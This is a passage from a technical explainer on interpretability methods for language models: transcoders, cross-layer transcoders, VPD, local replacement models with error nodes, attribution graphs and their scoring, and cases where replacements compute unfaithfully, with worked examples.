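There is another reason why the comparison favours VPD, which is that it trains on the model's output and the transcoders trained on each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues addressed this by training new transcoders on the KL divergence of the output. Some trained with every layer reading the original model's activations, and others with every layer reading the replacement's own activations, as in the global replacement test. They then tested each kind in both conditions. The table shows the increase in loss in nats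 for the per-layer transcoders and VPD:

| Method | Tested on the original's activations | Tested on the replacement's own |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the replacement's own | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. CLTs showed the same pattern. An increase of 3 nats in loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 95 percent less probability, on geometric average.

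This probably happens because the later transcoders learned to compensate for the systematic errors of the earlier ones. When those errors are absent, the compensation introduces errors. A transcoder that copied its own MLP accurately would do about equally well in both conditions. Training on the replacement's own activations can therefore produce a good score on the global test without making each layer a faithful copy of the original.

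Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile. Replacing a single layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, while replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. This shows roughly how much errors add up even in a very shallow model.

VPD's stability is good evidence that it stays closer to the original layers, although it was also trained under similar conditions, with random sets of components removed from random parts of the network. The evidence comes from the method's inventors and from one small model, where errors can compound over only four layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on activations did better than VPD on another test, which compared the directions learned in runs with different random starting points. Their average best-match cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this should count, since a network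 may have many equally valid decompositions.

The increase in loss also tests VPD in only one setting, with all the unneeded components switched off. Searching for harmful combinations of those components is a more demanding test, and VPD passes it only when the search is short. This test has no direct counterpart for transcoders, because their inactive features aren't parts of the original weights and there is no reason to expect switching them on to be harmless.

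Bushnaq and colleagues also expressed VPD's loss in terms of training compute. With only the needed components kept, in attention as well as the MLPs, the model did as well as the original had after about 12 percent of its training. The figure for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer, was similar, at 10 percent. The models differ too much in size and training for the comparison to show much about which method is better, but even this fairly successful replacement of a whole small model lost the improvement from roughly the last 88 percent of training.

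### What a global model would offer

A good global replacement model would let researchers make claims about every prompt at once. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. In a replacement model, researchers can look at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

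For a CLT, the weight from feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary most directly activate a feature in the first MLP layer. The top results included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they could tell, without looking at any text that activated the feature, that it responded to mostly Polish surnames.

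Ameisen and colleagues had some success with this approach on addition. They looked at the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most of the weights between them made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed features for answers that end in 5.

Outside such narrow areas, the weights are much harder to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They sampled 1,000 features and found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

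One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features occur together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The fraction is the average strength of $s$ across tokens, weighted by the strength of $t$. If $V_{st}$ is 0.5 and $s$ always has a strength of 4 when $t$ is active, the adjusted weight is 2. If the two never occur together, it is 0. The adjustment makes many connections easier to interpret, but it hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never occur together, so the adjusted weight is 0 even though the inhibition is complete. The adjustment can also make very small weights look important just because the features often occur together.

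These weights also leave out most of what attention does. A feature can affect later tokens through attention, but the size of that effect depends on attention weights, which the model computes separately for each prompt.

Even a weight that is easy to interpret describes the replacement model, which chooses a different next token from the original on half of the test prompts. Researchers can test whether one feature activates another by changing the first feature in the original model on a sample of prompts. It's much harder to establish that nothing else activates the second feature, because another cause could be in the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reconstruct. Claims about all prompts often depend on ruling out other causes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore do most of their analysis on one prompt at a time, adding the CLT's reconstruction errors back so that the replacement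 matches the original exactly on that prompt.

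## Explaining one prompt exactly: the local replacement model and its error nodes

A global replacement model can't explain the original model's answer to a prompt if its own answer is different. Researchers build a new local replacement model for each prompt and correct its errors on that prompt, so it always gives the same answer as the original.

### Building the model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model in four steps:

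1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output, every attention weight, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream to keep its size under control.
2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation numbers at their recorded values. Attention then moves fixed proportions of information between tokens, so it becomes a linear operation, as does normalisation.
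3. Replace every MLP layer with the features of a CLT. Per-layer transcoders also work.
4. At each layer $\ell$ and token $c$, add back the reconstruction error as a constant:

$$\varepsilon_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat{y}_c^\ell$$

Here $y_c^\ell$ is the recorded MLP output and $\hat{y}_c^\ell$ is the CLT's reconstruction of it. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a 20-token prompt needs 340 of these error vectors.

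The result matches the original exactly. Nothing before the first MLP layer has changed, so the features there receive the same input as the original layer. Their output plus the error is $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$, the original layer's output. The next layer therefore also receives the correct input, and so on up to the final probabilities.

The match would be perfect even if none of the CLT's features ever fired, because the errors would then contain the entire MLP outputs. So the match isn't evidence that the features explain anything. Similarly, VPD's extra terms make its components add up to the network's weights even if the components are useless.

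The corrections also work only on the prompt that produced them. Suppose a transcoder for the invented network has no features and always outputs the average, 2. On a token where the true output is 4, the error is 2, and adding it gives the right answer. If we add the same error on a token where the true output is 0, we get 4, which is further from 0 than the uncorrected output of 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives this as the reason the local replacement model behaves identically to the original model only on the given input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

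### From sparse feature circuits to error nodes

Including the error in the explanation is an older idea. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split activations in Pythia-70M into SAE features and an error:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

They treated both SAE features and SAE errors as parts of the model's computation, so each node in their circuits was a feature or an error at a particular token. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. For each node, they estimated how much the model's answer would change if the node took the value it has on a contrasting prompt, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one, and kept the nodes with large effects.

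Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on choosing the right verb form, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons. However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because one error node is a whole vector and may contain a lot of information. Performance fell severely when they removed all the residual-stream errors from the circuits, and less when they removed the errors of the attention and MLP outputs.

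Ablating a few nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's performance even with all the errors left in place, so the model still needed the features to do the task. Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using this to measure SAE quality. The replacement and completeness scores described below work on a similar principle.

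Other papers also use error terms. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) writes each residual-stream activation in GPT-2 as a sum of all earlier SAE features, plus an error for each SAE. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds SAE errors back, as Marks and colleagues did.

In a sparse feature circuit, an error depends on the activation, so the circuit can include the effects of earlier nodes on it. Each error in a local replacement model is instead a constant with no causes, and Ameisen and colleagues write that their error nodes "pop out of nowhere". This keeps the model's arithmetic simple, but anyone tracing a computation backwards has to stop at an error node, even though the missing part of the MLP output does have causes in the original model. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also notes that large noise terms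 make circuits harder to interpret.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of a local replacement model combine to produce its output. It has four kinds of nodes:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each feature active at a particular token.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and token.
- Output nodes, one for each likely next token. The open-source library of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, takes the ten most likely tokens or those that make up 95 percent of the probability, whichever is fewer.

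Edges start at embedding, feature or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. For a source feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\big)^\top J_{s,\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

The matrix $J$ covers all the linear routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen weights. If no route passes through attention and we ignore normalisation, $J$ is the identity, and the edge is the source's strength times the global weight $V_{st}$ between the two features. An error node's edge has the same form, except that the error vector replaces the source's strength and decoder directions.

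For example, a source feature with a strength of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder direction contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ through the residual stream. If a head also carries some of the source feature's output to a later token with an attention weight of 0.25, and the dot product after the head's transformation is 0.8, the source feature contributes $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ to the target feature at that token.

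Because everything except the features' thresholds is linear, each feature's reading is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature receives 3 from an earlier feature, 1 from an input token, −0.5 from another feature and 1.5 from an error node. Its reading is 5, and we know the source of each contribution, but we can't interpret the 1.5 from the error node.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also skips Texas. Hanna and colleagues found a Texas step in Gemma-2-2B on a nearly identical prompt, using their own cross-layer transcoder.

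### Measuring influence

A feature can affect the output through many paths, so Ameisen and colleagues add up its effects along all of them. They first take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges entering each node to sum to 1. In the example above, the absolute values are 3, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the error node's share is 1.5/6, or 25 percent.

Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences through paths of two steps, and so on. The total influence is

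$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series is finite because edges only run forward through the layers. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and each entry of $B$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths between two nodes. If there are several output nodes, their rows are averaged, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Taking absolute values discards the difference between promoting and suppressing. Strong positive and negative edges into the same feature both count as large influences, even though they may nearly cancel. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would raise the error's share in the example from 25 to 27 percent and ignore suppression.

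### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} B_{\text{out},\,e}$$

The rest traces back to errors, because only embedding and error nodes have no inputs. The score's denominator has to include the paths that start at errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the score as the fraction of paths from embeddings to outputs that run entirely through features. Taken literally, that fraction would always be 1 in these graphs, because no path from an embedding can pass through an error node.

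The completeness score asks how much of each node's input comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, and averages the answers with more weight on influential nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \big(1 - \sum_{\varepsilon} A_{t,\varepsilon}\big)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output, and the output has weight 1. The sum covers output and feature nodes.

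A small graph shows how the scores differ. An input token $e$ supplies all the input to feature $f_1$. Feature $f_2$ gets half of its input from $f_1$ and half from an error node. The output gets 0.8 of its input from $f_2$ and 0.2 from another error node.

There is only one path from the input to the output, so the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.40$. The errors supply the other 0.60, of which 0.40 comes through $f_2$ and 0.20 goes directly to the output. For completeness, the calculation is:

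| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $f_2$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $f_1$ | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 1.6 |

The completeness score is $1.6 / 2.2 \approx 0.73$. Completeness gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. The replacement score is stricter, because an error anywhere along a path reduces the credit for everything before it.

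Neither score measures whether anyone can understand the features. A replacement model that uses all of the original model's neurons as features has no error nodes, so it scores 1 on both, just as the identity decomposition scores perfectly on other measures of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that people's descriptions of features are usually too coarse, and the graph doesn't show this error.

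### How much influence comes from errors

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features, on the 18-layer model. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score | Influence from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
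| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The completeness scores are nearly the same, so nodes in the two graphs get about the same share of their input from errors. The replacement scores differ much more, probably because the paths have different lengths. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If each step keeps a share of influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These are close to the measured scores, although the agreement may be partly luck.

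Much of the CLT's advantage here therefore seems to come from taking fewer steps, since its error at each step is only slightly lower. Fewer steps make a graph easier to read, but the model may not take the CLT's shorter route. Across their 260 evaluation prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than anything else they tried. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

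Open replications report higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, gives a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. So only about a fifth of the influence on the output comes from errors, compared with 39 percent in the CLT example above. These CLTs get better graph scores even though they reconstruct activations less accurately. They explain only 70 to 80 percent of the variance, while the largest CLT for the 18-layer model has a normalised error of 11.5 percent.

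Different prompts might explain this. The evaluation prompts for the 18-layer model left out tokens that were easy to predict, while the example graph in *CLT-Forge*, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". The models and the numbers of active features also differ.

Both scores also rose with conversation length when *Turn-Averaged SAEs* measured them on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The reason is unknown, though the paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features. It is therefore safest to compare scores only on the same model and prompts. Ameisen and colleagues use their scores mainly to compare methods and to flag prompts that their approach handles badly.

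### What pruning costs

A complete attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80 percent by default. They then prune the edges similarly, keeping about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

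To measure the cost, they count the removed nodes as errors and recalculate the scores. These are the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read, but the share of influential input that comes from errors or removed nodes rises from 13 to 30 percent. Pruning can lower the replacement score even more than the completeness score. Removing $f_1$ from the small graph above lowers the completeness score from 0.73 to $0.8/1.8 \approx 0.44$, but it lowers the replacement score to zero because no path from the input is left.

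Papers often use different pruning settings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence, while the *circuit-tracer* package keeps 98 percent of edge influence by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. When Ameisen and colleagues build only part of a graph in this way, they count the unexplored nodes as errors while estimating which nodes matter.

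The diagrams in papers are smaller still, because researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and show only the most interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because they leave out dull but necessary features, such as those that activate when the prompt is a maths problem. Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and annotate attribution graphs, does score a chosen group of features. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only influence that comes through the grouped features. A replacement score on Neuronpedia may therefore measure only a selected part of a graph, while the replacement scores in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of CLTs and per-layer transcoders measure complete graphs.

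### When errors hide the answer

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, error nodes make the graph almost useless. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that would find and steal passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the model's answer, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised request were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised that the request was harmful.

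Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt is unlike the text that a CLT is usually trained on. But attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in the same way, so the method may work worst on prompts that safety researchers particularly want to explain.

The error nodes are still useful here because they show where the explanation stops. Lindsey and colleagues include them partly for this reason. Without them, the graph would show only a few causes for the refusal features, and a reader might mistake those for the whole explanation.

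Errors are one of several reasons graphs fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the method's release as free software, likewise describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

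### The gap left by frozen attention

Freezing attention leaves a gap that the error nodes don't show. An attention head computes which earlier tokens to attend to and moves information from them. An attribution graph includes the information that the head moved but treats the attention pattern as given.

One of the prompts for Haiku mentions visits to an Aunt Sally, then breaks off in the next sentence just after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". Language models often repeat patterns from earlier in the text in this way, which researchers call induction. The graph correctly shows strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

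Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The replacement score doesn't reflect this gap, because it counts influence that travels from an input token through frozen attention as explained. A graph could therefore score close to 1 and still miss the most important part of the computation.

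Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill it in. Before a head converts its scores into attention weights, its score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at the position doing the attending ($x_q$) and at the position it might attend to ($x_k$):

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If SAE features describe both activations, we can expand the product into a term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs made the head attend to that position. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so sorting is essential.

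In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend partly to any name and partly to names of aunts or uncles. An earlier group of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from the word before it. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Experiments that changed these features supported both explanations.

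A transcoder graph can connect features many layers apart, and the number of routes between them through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. If each layer has 12 heads and a residual connection, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may depend more on the particular prompt.

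They also tried keeping the transcoders and either replacing the attention layers with sparse features or adding SAEs for the attention outputs. In both cases, errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. Even the version they chose explains the attention scores but not the attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. A researcher still has to check by hand why a head didn't attend somewhere else.

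Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. These contribute nothing to the sum, so the graph is exact without them, but a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are on by default, and features for well-known people or things turn them off. When the model invents a fact about somebody, the reason may be that an "unable to answer" feature was off. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, one with a well-known name and one with an unknown name, and focus on features that are active on at least one prompt in each pair.

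### Local and global models compared

| | Global replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | Any | One |
| Next token matches the original | On 50% of test prompts, for the largest 18-layer CLT | Always |
| Attention weights | Recomputed as the replacement runs | Fixed at the original's values |
| Reconstruction errors | Carry over into later layers and compound | Enter the graph as constants |
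| Main evidence of quality | Agreement with the original's output | Share of influence that doesn't come from errors |

The local model matches the original by construction, so its agreement, unlike the global model's, is not evidence for its features. The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of the computation those features cover, but only experiments on the original model can test whether that model works as the graph describes.

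The two models also support different claims. A local graph can support the claim that Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas, because it covers the actual answer and shows how much of the influence came from errors. But it doesn't show that Haiku always finds a state's capital by first identifying the state. The attention weights, active features and errors would all be different on another prompt, so even a small change to the wording requires a new graph.

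The global weight between a Texas feature and a "say Austin" feature is a better starting point for general claims, but the global model has no error nodes to indicate other causes that its features miss.

Tools such as circuit-tracer make it fairly easy to produce graphs for many prompts on open models. This may not combine the advantages of both, though, because different features may be active on each prompt, even when the model seems to be doing the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts for Haiku to complete with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Hanna and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to combine the circuits for individual prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

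## How a replacement can match the model and compute differently

A local replacement model always gives the original model's answer, because researchers add its errors back. But even a transcoder with no errors to add back might not work the way the original layer does. Training only compares outputs on a sample of inputs, and many different functions agree on any sample. In the invented network, the transcoder that wrote $2b$ in place of $b + c$ was right only when $b$ and $c$ were equal. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned "a fundamentally different input/output function" from the model's, and could fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

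They hope to make this less likely by training on varied text and by making the CLT match the MLP output at every layer instead of only the final prediction. Olah's comparison with sorting supports the second choice, since sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every operation can differ little in how they sort.

But the comparison may be too reassuring. One "operation" for a transcoder is a whole MLP layer, which can have thousands of neurons, so it could match the layer's output but compute it differently. A sorting program could also print the right contents of memory after every step without using them, by working out each one from the original list. A CLT can do something similar because its early features can write the outputs of much later layers. Researchers have found both kinds of divergence in small networks with known mechanisms.

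### A feature that memorises one data point

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then replaced a fraction of the data with one repeated point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and a new kind of feature appeared:

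$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The feature fires on $p$ and outputs $p$, which is correct because the absolute value of $p$ is $p$. With $w = 2$ and $b = 5$, for example, its strength on $p$ is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$. It fires on other inputs only if $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is more than 2.5, which happens for about one in 400 inputs even when all three are non-zero.

The ordinary features for positive $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ now have to stay off on $p$, or the output would be twice as large as it should be. Olah found that these features had rotated to do this. A simple version replaces $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, which is 0 on $p$ and still correct when only $x_1$ is active. It is wrong on some other inputs, so the transcoder is sparser but has slightly more error.

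The exchange pays only if the point is repeated and training rewards sparsity. The original mechanism needs three active features on $p$, and the memorising one needs one. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data and each active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, memorising $p$ saves an average of

$$(3 - 1)\,\lambda r = 2\lambda r$$

With no repetition or no sparsity penalty, this is zero, and memorising is not worth the extra error. In experiments that fit this account, Olah varied both settings and found that their product determined whether such features formed. These features were only beginning to form when $p$ made up 5 percent of the data.

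The transcoder matches the layer on $p$ but computes the output differently, which we can see by changing $p$. If we set $x_1$ to 0, the original layer outputs $(0, 1, 1)$. In our simple version, the memorising feature switches off and the rotated features output $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Changing one input has made the outputs for the other two wrong, although the original layer treats each input separately. Olah suggests penalising this kind of mismatch during training by comparing how the layer's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input.

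A memorising feature would be faithful if the model had also memorised the point, as language models surely do with some text. But a transcoder can learn such a feature from its training data whether or not the model has one. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so the conditions in Olah's example are realistic, but that transcoder had only one layer to learn and went wrong mainly near a single point.

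### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a paper listed at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a more serious failure in a network that the researchers built by hand. Its inputs $q$, $r$, $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes

$$(q \text{ XOR } r) \text{ AND } (s \text{ XOR } t)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons, which together detect whether each pair differs:

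$$e = \text{ReLU}(q - r - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(r - q - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(s - t - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(t - s - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

A CLT and per-layer transcoders trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT's eight working features were all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the second layer's output directly.

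Four features are enough for such a shortcut. The feature $\text{ReLU}(q - r + s - t - 3)$ is 1 on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 on the other 15. Three more features with different signs cover the other true cases, and the sum of all four equals $i$ on every input. The CLT's graph would then show the inputs causing the answer directly, even though the model computes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ in between.

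Comparing the true circuit with a lookup table shows why sparsity favours this. The table has 12 first-layer features, one for each input on which at least one pair differs. Each feature writes everything that both layers should output on its input.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Active features, true circuit | Active features, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 1/4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
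| Neither pair differs | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The trained CLT was a less tidy lookup table, with about two active features per input. This was probably because the researchers standardised the activations, so an inactive neuron's output was no longer zero.

The CLT's loss penalizes the shortcut only lightly because the penalty grows little when a feature writes to additional layers. The penalty, $\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a)$, depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors when they are joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length only $\sqrt{N}$. With $c\,a = 1$, the penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ for writing to one layer and $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ for writing to two. Using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 1.52. In a top-k CLT, writing to more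 layers doesn't increase L0, which counts each active feature once regardless of how many layers it writes to.

Shallow circuits usually need many more features than deep ones. Here, the lookup table needs 12 and the true circuit needs 5. But the sparsity penalty applies to active features, so a large dictionary of rarely active ones is no obstacle until the dictionary runs out of room. This could happen quickly, because with 20 pairs to check instead of two, the lookup table would need a feature for each of $2^{20}$, or about a million, true cases. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for more complicated computations, which would force a CLT to learn more of the intermediate steps.

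### Whether unusual inputs are the right test

When the team first published the work, a reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network gave very different outputs. The reader thought faithfulness was about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, and any input other than 1 or −1 would qualify.

The four shortcut features above can fail this test. On the input $(2, -1, 1, 1)$, the original network has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while all four features output 0. But on $(0.8, -0.8, 0.8, -0.8)$, which is also outside the training data, the original network and the shortcut both output 0.2.

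Lange, one of the researchers, thought the test was a good idea and said it might be connected to a result they couldn't explain, that CLTs did badly on memorised text. But he didn't think faithfulness was the same as generalising to unusual inputs. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but an explanation of how one worked would be wrong about the other. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

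Another reader asked whether the difference mattered, since a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the network used two steps.

The disagreement is smaller if we count changes to the network's internals as unusual inputs to its later layers. If we erase $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ after the first layer, the original network can never output 1, but the shortcut works as before. Anyone who plans to edit a model would want to predict this, so the missing step in the toy network matters even by the first reader's standard. The two ways of multiplying would also respond differently if we interrupted them halfway. It is harder to say why the difference between two circuits would matter if they agreed on every input and every intervention.

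### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The same researchers looked for signs of the problem in real models, where the true circuits are unknown. They trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and compared it with per-layer transcoders trained the same way. The CLT often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders used about the same number in every layer.

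They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a few dozen prompts, including memorised text and ordinary sentences. Every layer contributed a similar amount to the most likely next token in the per-layer transcoder graphs, while nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs.

We would expect these results if CLTs skip steps, but also if they work as intended, since an early feature that replaces a chain of repeats gets the credit for all of them. The Gemma comparison also used a CLT and transcoders from different teams, so some of the difference may come from how each team trained them.

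Zhuo and colleagues' independent results from Qwen3-8B only partly agree. Their CLTs, with or without the JumpReLU activation, used the most features at layer 16 of 36, so the first layer doesn't always dominate. But the early layers got more features than their errors seemed to justify, with 13.8 at layer 3, and the last layers got very few, although their error was around 25 percent when every layer had the same number of features. Zhuo and colleagues agree that this is because early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

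The joined decoder length may also explain less about how features spread across layers than the team thought. A reader of the original post trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models with a penalty that sums each layer's decoder length, which should remove the discount for writing to many layers, but the spread changed little. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that changing the penalty this way won't be enough.

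In one case, Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies a lot of free software, and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders' graph had two groups of features near the output. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. The CLT's graph had a feature for saying "sell", but it was connected mostly to features in the first two layers, and the researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Someone reading the CLT's graph would conclude that the model looks up the memorised text, while the per-layer transcoders' graph suggests that it combines memory with general grammar.

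The verb-list features also worked outside the licence. They fired in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is good evidence that the features correspond to something the model can use, but it doesn't show how much the model relied on them to complete the real licence. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the memorised text, while the per-layer transcoders included a step the model didn't take.

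### The Copenhagen chain

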